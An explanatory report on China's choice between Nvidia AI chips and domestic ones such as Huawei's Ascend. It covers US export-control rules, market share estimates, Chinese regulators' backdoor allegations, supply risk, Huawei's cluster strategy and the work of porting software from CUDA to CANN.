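# Should China rely on its own AI chips or keep buying Nvidia's?

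## The choice China faces and how it arose

Chinese companies train and run their AI models on chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates much of the world market for AI chips, and from domestic designers, the largest of which is Huawei. Since 2022 the US government has restricted what Nvidia may sell to China, and since 2025 the Chinese government has steered companies away from some of what Nvidia could still sell. Officials, AI companies, engineers and chipmakers in China disagree about how far and how fast to move away from Nvidia.

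China has four options. It could buy freely from Nvidia, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues it should. The big Chinese internet companies would probably do this if nobody stopped them, judging by their past orders. China could instead ration its purchases, an option towards which the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body that reviews Chinese firms' orders for Nvidia's H200 chip, leans. A third option is to rent chips in data centres abroad, which would most benefit Chinese AI developers who want chips that Washington will not license for China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* listed third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain that remained open. Finally, China could build all its chips at home, which Beijing is pushing for and which would benefit Huawei most.

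A company can combine several of these options, for instance by training a model on rented Nvidia chips and then running it on Huawei's. The technical reasons for splitting the work this way come up throughout the dispute.

### What an AI chip does

A neural network works by multiplying numbers and adding the products, and an AI chip does a great many of these operations at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes two core components, a logic die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. HBM, which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies, sits beside the logic die and supplies it with data. If the memory is too slow to keep up with the arithmetic, the logic die is idle much of the time.

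Training means computing a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from data. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, usually for weeks or months, and the chips must keep exchanging results. Epoch AI notes that as the number of chips grows, communication takes up more of the time and arithmetic units sit idle. Training therefore benefits from fast links between chips as well as fast chips.

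Inference means running the finished model to answer users, and an operator can spread this work over many smaller groups of chips. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it produces the answer piece by piece, rereading the model's parameters from memory for each piece, so memory speed usually limits how fast it can answer.

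### The layers of the stack

A working AI computer depends on several separate industries, starting with chip design and manufacturing. Nvidia designs its chips and has the Taiwanese foundry TSMC make them, while Huawei relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading foundry. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from specialist memory makers such as South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, and China's CXMT is now expanding its output. Networking joins the chips into one machine. Programmers use the chips through software, which is CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei's Ascend chips.

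Full-stack self-reliance means domestic control of every one of these layers. People often confuse it with the much smaller step of replacing Nvidia's design with a Chinese one. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, is a Chinese design, but a teardown that Epoch AI cites found that it contained logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. A data centre that replaced its Nvidia chips with 910Cs would have avoided American limits on finished chips but would still have depended on foreign factories, which Washington can also restrict.

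That dependence has shrunk but not disappeared. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About 510,000 of them, a third, would use HBM that Huawei had stockpiled from abroad or obtained through smuggling. Even the United States does not meet the full-stack standard. According to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), no single country can build an advanced AI chip on its own.

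### How Washington measures a chip

American export rules turn on a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set out the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, in theory, multiply two numbers and add a third at most. The 2 is there because datasheets count that step as two operations. TPP is therefore the datasheet speed multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, the main threshold for control.

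Two Nvidia chips matter most for China. The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with the rules. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its 16-bit speed as 148 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,400. The H200 is a full-strength chip of the same generation. Nvidia advertises a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, but this assumes a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, which is half that, or about 989 trillion. The H200's TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800, between six and seven times the H20's.

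Nvidia deliberately kept the H20's TPP, at 2,368, just below a second limit. BIS also controls data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more if they pack enough performance into each square millimetre of silicon, and the limit falls to 1,600 for still denser chips. That lower limit is why the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, can describe the H200 as exceeding the thresholds almost tenfold, although its TPP is a little over three times the main one.

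TPP doesn't measure memory, which Nvidia cut far less than computing power. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200. It has about 15% of the H200's computing power and 83% of its memory bandwidth.

In inference, the H20's reduced arithmetic capacity matters mainly when the chip serves many users at once, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits on a single H20. To write one token (a word or a piece of one) for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes, which the H20 can do about 57 times a second and the H200 about 69 times. Each token also takes about 140 billion operations, which the H20 could perform more than 1,000 times a second, so with one user most of its arithmetic capacity is unused. Operators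 usually serve many users from each reading of the parameters. On these figures, and ignoring the memory traffic that each conversation adds, the H20 runs short of arithmetic capacity at around 18 simultaneous users and the H200 at around 100.

When the H20's specifications emerged in late 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that it was over 20% faster at language-model inference than the H100, Nvidia's flagship at the time. Most of that lead comes from the H20's memory, which is nearly a fifth faster. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reported pending orders for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, from buyers including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. It also reported that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, so the chip's slower arithmetic did not limit it to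 inference.

### How Washington opened and closed supply

Before 2018, US policy let companies across the semiconductor supply chain sell China a range of products and services, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2019 the US government barred Huawei from buying some of the most powerful chips and chipmaking machinery, which gave the company a pressing reason to develop its own supply. Other Chinese companies could still buy from Nvidia, and switching to domestic chips would have meant giving up performance and familiar software for little in return.

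The restriction became national on October 7, 2022, when BIS released a rule published six days later as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It covered advanced chips, computers containing them and certain manufacturing equipment, and BIS justified it by China's military modernisation and surveillance. The chip controls applied above thresholds for processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which the analyst Gregory Allen described in *Written Testimony* to a House of Representatives committee as a degraded H100 developed for the Chinese market. Chinese buyers had reason to worry about future supply, but they still had a close substitute that ran the same software. The equipment controls made a domestic alternative more attractive but also harder to manufacture.

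BIS closed the gap a year later with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that BIS replaced link speed, the measure Nvidia had designed its chips for China around, with total performance and performance density. The new rule restricted the H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just inside the new limits.

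Chinese buyers had learned that a chip they could legally buy one year might be unobtainable the next, and the legal replacement was now far weaker for training. Some were already hedging. SemiAnalysis reported in the same late-2023 article that several large Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei's Ascend 910B, which it placed between Nvidia's A100 and H100 in performance. In a published comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress relayed a warning to BIS that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would take the market American companies left. BIS replied that it shared the concern about disadvantaging US companies and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible.

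In April 2025 the Trump administration also required a licence for the H20. Nvidia estimated that this would cost it $5.5 billion, according to *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*. Three months later the administration reversed course and said it would approve licences, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August it made the licences conditional on receiving a share of Nvidia's revenue from the Chinese sales.

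These five months probably changed the argument in China more than the earlier rules had. Nvidia had built the H20 to comply with Washington's published limits, but Washington blocked its sale anyway, then allowed it again during a trade dispute and charged for permission. Chinese companies could no longer protect themselves by choosing a compliant chip. Even a buyer who thought the H20 better than anything Huawei made had to consider whether the next order would arrive. Beijing had meanwhile developed its own objections, and in 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. When Washington loosened its restrictions further in January 2026, with case-by-case licences for the H200, the main resistance came from the Chinese side.

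### The market in 2026

Huang told the Associated Press, in the interview that ABC News quotes, that Nvidia held about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. He blames the controls for the loss, so a high starting figure helps his case, but nobody disputes that Nvidia's share fell.

TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) summarises the newest figures, which come from a report by the market research firm IDC that Reuters saw in October 2026. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 data-centre AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, and Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip company, had 5%. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's count for the whole of 2025 as about 4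 million cards, of which Nvidia sold 2.2 million. ABC News reports that the investment research firm Bernstein estimates a much steeper fall for Nvidia.

| Estimate | Nvidia | Huawei | Cambricon |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2025 (The Decoder) | 55% | about 20% | about 3% |
| IDC, first half of 2026 (TechNode) | 34% | 28% | 5% |
| Bernstein, 2025 (ABC News) | about 40% | about 40% | not given |
| Bernstein, forecast for 2026 (ABC News) | about 8% | about 50% | not given |

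A third firm, TrendForce, measures the market for AI servers. It forecasts that in 2026 all foreign suppliers together will have 21% of this market, domestic chip companies will have 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves will make up 23% (reported in Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*).

These firms cannot all be counting the same thing. For 2025, which is already over, IDC gives Nvidia alone 55%, while TrendForce gives all foreign suppliers 34%. Bernstein's forecast of 8% is also hard to reconcile with IDC's shipments. For the 678,000 chips Nvidia had delivered by June to be 8% of the market, the market would have to be about 8.5 million chips, more than double IDC's total for 2025. IDC's half-year count is the better guide to what has shipped. The forecasts, both from June, are best read as evidence of where analysts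 thought the market was heading.

Even a correct count of chips is a poor measure of computing power, because the chips differ so much. IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply that the average Ascend chip has a little under 60% of an H100's processing performance, and the H200 matches the H100 on that measure. The combined processing performance of Nvidia's 678,000 chips would be less than a third of what Huawei shipped in the same months if they were all H20s, and about twice what Huawei shipped if they were all H200s.

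Li (2026) reported in July that Chinese suppliers had passed half of China's AI chip market, but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

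## Whether relying on Nvidia is a security and supply risk

The Chinese government makes three arguments against relying on Nvidia: that someone abroad could track or disable the chips, that Washington could stop deliveries, and that buying from Nvidia slows the growth of China's own industry. Chinese regulators put tracking and shutdown first in 2025, although there is much stronger evidence that deliveries are at risk.

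### Could someone track or disable the chips?

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia over the risk of "backdoors", hidden ways to bypass a device owner's controls, in its H20 chip. Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume about two weeks earlier. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's statement in full. The CAC wrote that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature, and that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material.

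The CAC invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which let regulators summon a company when they discover significant security risks. A summons is not a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the largest likely fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. In 2023 the CAC took less than two months to fail the American memory maker Micron in such a review. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products, and other companies became wary of them too.

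Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. Nvidia has an obvious interest in denying the charge, but the CAC released no technical evidence with its statement and appears to have published none since.

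Nobody has publicly demonstrated a hidden backdoor, meaning a function that Nvidia secretly built into the H20s it sold. A location check needs no secret hardware. A server sends the chip a request, the chip signs its reply with a key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the request, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. Passing the signal through a relay adds delay, which only makes the chip look farther away.

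Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that uses such delays to locate chips, and that customers could choose whether to install it. A year later Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the US Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect and prevent smuggling. The CAC was therefore right that Nvidia could track its chips. But timing a chip's responses doesn't let anyone switch it off, and the claim about remote shutdown remains unsupported.

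The US government could also require Nvidia to add such features. In May 2025, House members Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to carry "security mechanisms" that detect smuggling or exploitation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification. The bill was still not law on November 23, 2026, when Senator Tom Cotton urged Congress to pass it, according to Global Times' *US politicians push stricter chip curbs on China amid Jensen Huang's return* (2026).

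This possibility ought to worry a Chinese buyer most, because Nvidia's good faith would not protect against it. Huang told the senators that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". The bill, however, targets chips that end up where they are not allowed. A company that bought H20s under licence has little to fear from software that shows they are in China, but would have more to fear if Congress later required a shutdown function. Disconnecting a data centre from the internet would block a remote shutdown command, but it would not help if the chips were designed to stop working unless they regularly received permission to continue.

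The security argument is strongest for government and military systems, where even a small chance of foreign access is unacceptable. Ten days before regulators summoned Nvidia, China's Ministry of State Security recommended domestic chips for key confidential posts. Security is a weaker reason for ByteDance to keep H20s out of a data centre that serves videos and chatbots.

### Could Washington stop deliveries?

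Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China for three months in 2025. When CNN asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that July whether the company's chips would help the Chinese military, he said it "simply can't rely on" them because Washington could limit them at any time. He meant to reassure Americans, but Chinese buyers such as Alibaba could draw the same conclusion.

Events in November 2026 strengthened the case that relying on Nvidia is a supply risk. Nvidia stopped shipping chips to China that Washington had previously licensed, and the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on shipments through third countries. The department also put a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

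A bill called the AI OVERWATCH Act would also give Congress advance notice of some chip sales and a chance to block them, according to Castro (2026) in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Dominic Chiu of the consultancy Eurasia Group expects Congress and the White House to clash more openly over enforcement (ChinaTechNews.com, *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift*, 2026). A Chinese company planning a data centre for 2028 would have to guess whether Congress or the White House will prevail.

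China can retaliate against a cutoff, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that the United States could impose one "at will". China dominates production of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in products from semiconductors to ammunition, and it had suspended a ban on exporting them to the United States as part of a 2025 trade truce. The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* (2026) gives November 27 as the scheduled end of the suspension and January 10 as the end of the truce. But this leverage did not stop the Commerce Department from tightening its rules the same week Trump visited China for a summit with Xi Jinping.

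The supply risk is real, but it does not by itself justify refusing chips that are for sale today. A chip already in a Chinese data centre keeps working after Washington bans further shipments, though its owner may lose software updates and spare parts. A buyer worried only about a cutoff would buy as many chips as possible before it came, while developing an alternative. To justify turning down H20s, Beijing also had to argue that buying them does harm.

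### Does buying from Nvidia keep China dependent?

On July 15, 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". He described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best product. Geopolitechs observed that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent belittled it and said that selling it could curb Huawei's growth. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that it had asked for H20 sales to resume.

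The Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported in August that some senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks "insulting" and that regulators responded by discouraging purchases. The remarks may well explain when regulators acted, but Beijing had already chosen to build up its own chip industry. Mueller notes in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that China launched a $47 billion state semiconductor fund in May 2024, more than a year before Lutnick spoke.

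Engineers who write for CUDA build up code and habits that are hard to transfer to other platforms. Meanwhile, a domestic chipmaker without demanding customers finds fewer of the faults in its chips. In *黄仁勋回归*, a Shanghai Securities News article, 郭 (2026) argues that large-scale commercial use could give Chinese chips the heavy workloads and engineering feedback they have lacked.

Huang agrees with this reasoning when he speaks to Americans. *黄仁勋回归英伟达，中国企业更应抓紧自主创新* (彭, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, summarises Huang as telling US regulators and investors that China is less likely to develop its own high-end chips while Nvidia dominates its market. Chinese officials who believe him have a reason not to buy Nvidia's chips.

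Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that anyone can create such dependence. Scissors (2026) argues in *US-China* that Huang ignores Xi's demonstrated intent to make China less dependent on the world. If Scissors is right, Beijing could buy more Nvidia chips and Chinese chip development would still continue.

How much buying from Nvidia hurts Huawei depends largely on whether Huawei has chips it cannot sell. If a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output and customers take everything it makes, an extra order for Nvidia does not reduce Huawei's sales in the short run. The harm would then come mainly from developers continuing to write software for Nvidia's CUDA platform. Beijing could reduce that harm by reserving some projects for domestic chips, without discouraging every purchase from Nvidia.

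### How the argument became policy in 2025

State media publicized the accusation. The day after the summons, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran a commentary asking how China could trust Nvidia. On August 10, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and reminded buyers that they could choose not to buy it. These statements signaled official displeasure but had no legal force.

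Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported on August 12 that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national-security work. The government did not publish the notices. Nvidia replied that the H20 was not meant for military use or government infrastructure, and that China had enough domestic chips for those purposes.

In September the Financial Times reported, again from unnamed people, that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a lower-end chip Nvidia had made for China. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. Regulators had reportedly concluded that Chinese processors now matched or beat the Nvidia products that US rules allowed into China. That reasoning differs from the argument in the summons, because a backdoor would be just as dangerous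 in a chip with no Chinese equivalent. It suggests that regulators were also protecting a market for domestic suppliers.

The strictest reported measure came in November 2025, when authorities told state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips. Castro treats this as a reported order rather than a published rule, and the original Reuters story relied on unnamed sources. According to Reuters, projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while regulators would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

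Nvidia's accounts suggest the pressure worked. The company sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, after pending orders exceeded $16 billion earlier in the year. Its finance chief blamed geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. Washington's licensing terms may also have put off some buyers, so Chinese guidance may not explain the whole fall.

### The antitrust case

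On September 15, 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's antitrust authority, announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the Anti-Monopoly Law. The case concerned Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, for about $7 billion. SAMR had approved the purchase on conditions, including that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. SAMR did not specify in the announcement which conditions Nvidia had breached.

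The case probably concerns Nvidia's promise to supply China, since US export rules later prohibited it from delivering many of its best products. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects. Chinese law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's annual sales, so the case could cost Nvidia far more than the CAC's summons.

The timing of SAMR's finding against Nvidia made it look like a negotiating tactic. SAMR had opened the investigation in December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its chip controls, and it announced the finding while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid. Bessent, who led the American side, complained of poor timing. The Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that SAMR had reached its conclusion weeks earlier and held it back to give China more leverage. None of this proves that the legal complaint was baseless, since a regulator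 with a real case can also time its announcement strategically.

After Trump and Xi agreed to their truce, the White House said in November 2025 that China would move to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including antitrust cases. The White House did not name Nvidia, and it is unclear whether SAMR, China's market regulator, has formally closed its Nvidia case. If the truce lapses in January 2027, Beijing could reopen or resume the case.

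### Huang's defence and the split in Washington

Huang argues for continued trade on the grounds that Chinese developers gain from the best available hardware, while controls drive them to Huawei. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure that had spurred Chinese competitors on. Chinese companies' behaviour supports his claim about hardware, since Castro notes that they still seek Nvidia's most powerful processors, including through data centres abroad. His claim about Huawei is harder to test. Its shipments nearly doubled in the year to mid-2026, but Beijing was steering customers towards it over the same period, so American controls cannot explain all of the growth.

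Some Americans accept Huang's reasoning. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, favours enforcement against specific violators over broad restrictions that would benefit Chinese competitors. Mueller argues that the United States is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers.

Their opponents care more about how much computing power China has now. When H20 sales resumed in 2025, leading Democratic senators objected that such chips gave China capabilities that Chinese chips could not. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned that the chips would be used to train models for the Chinese military. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that America should sell its computing power to the world but not to China.

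The two camps are partly arguing about different periods. Denying chips to China could slow its AI companies this year and still leave Huawei stronger in 2030. Whether that would benefit Washington overall depends on how much the next few years matter and how much Huawei would have grown anyway.

Relying on Nvidia exposes China to changes in US policy. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a license to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. In July Nvidia said the US government had assured it that licenses would be granted. That same month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor security risks in the H20. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors.

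At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit. Huang conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China but said the company had followed the rules. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, the official who had wanted Chinese developers "addicted", in case he failed to appear on December 17.

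In his written statement, Huang held to the principle that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and added that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He did not argue for selling more to China. This is discouraging for a Chinese buyer because Huang is the most prominent American opponent of the controls. Even if he persuaded Washington, China would get its chips later than American companies and in smaller numbers.

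### Beijing's response to Huang's return

Chinese commentators did not expect Jensen Huang's reinstatement to change much. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Bloomberg, in the report republished by The Straits Times, that the decisive question for Beijing was whether Washington changed the restrictions themselves. In the National Business Daily article *黄仁勋回归，是资本市场困局短期最优解，但不是最终解*, 杜 (2026) argued that China could not fill its computing gap by importing Nvidia's older chips and would have to improve its own chips, memory, networking and software.

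The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the *People's Daily*, commented on November 24, within hours of the announcement. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, said a Global Times editorial that day warned against expecting looser controls and stressed the need for semiconductor self-reliance. Global Times' *Jensen Huang’s dramatic reinstatement* (2026) never mentions self-reliance in chips. It urges China to "remain vigilant" and predicts further "witch hunts" in the form of investigation letters, delayed export licences and congressional hearings. It argues that such measures need never be confirmed, because the uncertainty alone makes companies restrict themselves. Beijing's campaign against the H20 had worked in much the same way. The CAC never substantiated its accusation and the government never published its guidance, but Chinese companies largely stopped buying the chip.

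## Whether Chinese chips and software can replace Nvidia's

In 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly concluded that domestic processors matched or beat the Nvidia chips that US rules allowed into China. That was fair in terms of raw computing speed. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, five times as many as Nvidia's H20. But Nvidia had deliberately weakened the H20. To replace Nvidia altogether, Chinese companies would have to compete with the chips the US bars from sale to China, give engineers software they can work with, and make enough chips for the whole country.

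### Huawei's plan

Huawei plans to make up for weaker chip manufacturing with bigger machines. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen, predicted that mainland China would lag in manufacturing "for a relatively long time". Huawei would therefore join thousands of chips into "SuperPoDs", groups with links fast enough for the chips to work as one computer. Xu also promised a new chip generation about once a year, each with double the computing power of the last: the Ascend 950 in 2026, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. To win over programmers, Huawei would open-source most of CANN, its software layer, by the end of 2025.

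By September 2026 Huawei was ahead of this schedule. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reported that the company had split the Ascend 960 into two chips and would deliver the training version three quarters early. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) reported that Huawei planned an Ascend 980 for 2029. Huawei also launched the Atlas 960E SuperPoD, which joins up to 4,096 chips and performs 8 exaflops (8 million trillion operations per second) on 8-bit numbers, according to Huawei (2026). That is about 2,000 trillion operations per second per chip, as Xu had promised for the 960. The machine is much smaller than the 15,488-chip one Xu had announced for late 2027.

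The number of systems in use has also grown. Xu counted more than 300 of Huawei's 384-chip systems in September 2025, and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) put the figure above 1,000 a year later. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) reports that SuperPoDs built from the Ascend 950 have entered commercial service. It gives the previous maximum as 1,024 chips per system, although Xu had promised 8,192. Epoch AI describes the 8,192-chip design as eight pods of 1,024 chips joined by another layer of switches, so Huawei may have delivered only single pods so far.

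### Do large clusters make up for weaker chips?

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Its main rival in 2025 was Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. Each system's total speed is its number of chips times the peak speed of each chip, and its energy efficiency is that total divided by its power draw. The speeds below are in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of operations per second. The power figures are SemiAnalysis estimates from April 2025.

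| 2025 comparison | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit speed per chip | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| Total peak speed | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Power draw | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |
| Speed per kilowatt | 0.54 petaflops | 1.24 petaflops |

Huawei's system was 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's but did only 43% as much work per kilowatt. China can probably spare the electricity. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire counts power generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States. Chips are harder to spare, and Huawei's system needed more than five times as many as Nvidia's to reach that speed.

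Huawei's newest machine, the Atlas 960E, has a larger lead over Nvidia in total speed. Xu claimed that the planned 8,192-chip Atlas 950, rated at 8 exaflops, would have 6.7 times the computing power of the rack Nvidia was preparing for late 2026. The Atlas 960E reaches the same 8 exaflops with half as many chips. It still uses 4,096 chips to Nvidia's 72, so each Nvidia chip is more than eight times as fast. Huawei says new optical links save over 550 kilowatts, but the efficiency comparison can't be updated without the machine's total power draw. Nvidia claims its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the generation in the table, so Huawei would have needed a similar improvement just to stay at 43% of Nvidia's efficiency.

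A system also reaches its peak speed only when every chip is busy, which depends on how quickly the chips can exchange data. Each chip in the CloudMatrix 384 can send 0.4 terabytes per second to the others, compared with 0.9 in Nvidia's rack, and in both systems all the chips can send at full speed at once. Huawei can't maintain this across thousands of chips, because data for a distant chip in its larger machines passes through shared connections that may be congested. Engineers therefore have to arrange the work so that the heaviest traffic stays between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but notes that Huawei has not published the bandwidth figures needed to judge them.

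### What happens when code moves from CUDA to CANN

Most AI developers write their models in Python using PyTorch, an open-source framework. PyTorch breaks a model into operations such as matrix multiplication. It runs each operation by calling a kernel, a small program tuned to a particular chip. The kernels for Nvidia chips come from CUDA and its libraries, which Nvidia has refined since 2007.

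To move the code to Ascend, an engineer installs CANN and an adapter called torch_npu, then changes the instructions that place data on an Nvidia chip to name an Ascend chip instead. McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* explains that torch_npu connects PyTorch to CANN and Huawei's drivers. When the program calls a matrix multiplication, the adapter passes the call to CANN's version of that operation. A model built entirely from common operations may need few other changes.

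Anything outside that common set can cause problems. Leading developers write many of their own kernels in CUDA for speed, and torch_npu can't translate these, so engineers must rewrite them for Ascend. Third-party extensions may not work either. Because Huawei maintains torch_npu outside PyTorch's main code, PyTorch's developers don't automatically test their changes against it, and an update can break a working program. Once the program runs, engineers still have to check that its results are correct and find out why it is slow.

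Users of Huawei's chips get less help with software problems than Nvidia's customers do. In February 2025 an intern who had spent six months working on the Ascend 910B called the experience "a road full of pitfalls". Solutions were hard to find online, and some problems only Huawei's engineers could fix. Huawei has since announced that CANN, its software for Ascend chips, is fully open-source and supports PyTorch and other common tools. Outsiders can now repair the software themselves, though it will take time for enough of them to learn how.

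Moving a finished model to Huawei's Ascend chips is easier than moving its training. Developers can export the model to ONNX, a standard file format, and run it there without carrying over the training code. Some operations don't export cleanly, but engineers don't have to keep training running for weeks without a fault.

Huawei built CANN as a separate platform. Some smaller Chinese chipmakers, such as Moore Threads, instead offer software that closely imitates CUDA's interface, so engineers can convert existing code with a tool and recompile it. This makes switching from Nvidia much easier. But Nvidia decides what goes into each version of CUDA and designs it around its own hardware, so the imitators are always catching up. Their customers also keep writing code that would run on Nvidia's chips if they switched back.

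Huawei has moved some way towards compatibility. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 adds hardware support for the style of execution on which Nvidia built CUDA. Programmers can also write kernels in a language such as TileLang, which can be compiled for different chips. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, wrote most of the kernels for its V4 models in TileLang, but it still used hand-written CUDA versions as the reference for checking them.

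One researcher estimated that moving an established operation to Ascend could add at least 50% to a project's time and expense, according to an August 2026 South China Morning Post article summarised in ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026). Moving an open-source model might take only a few developers and several extra weeks, while a difficult migration could occupy about ten engineers for more than half a year.

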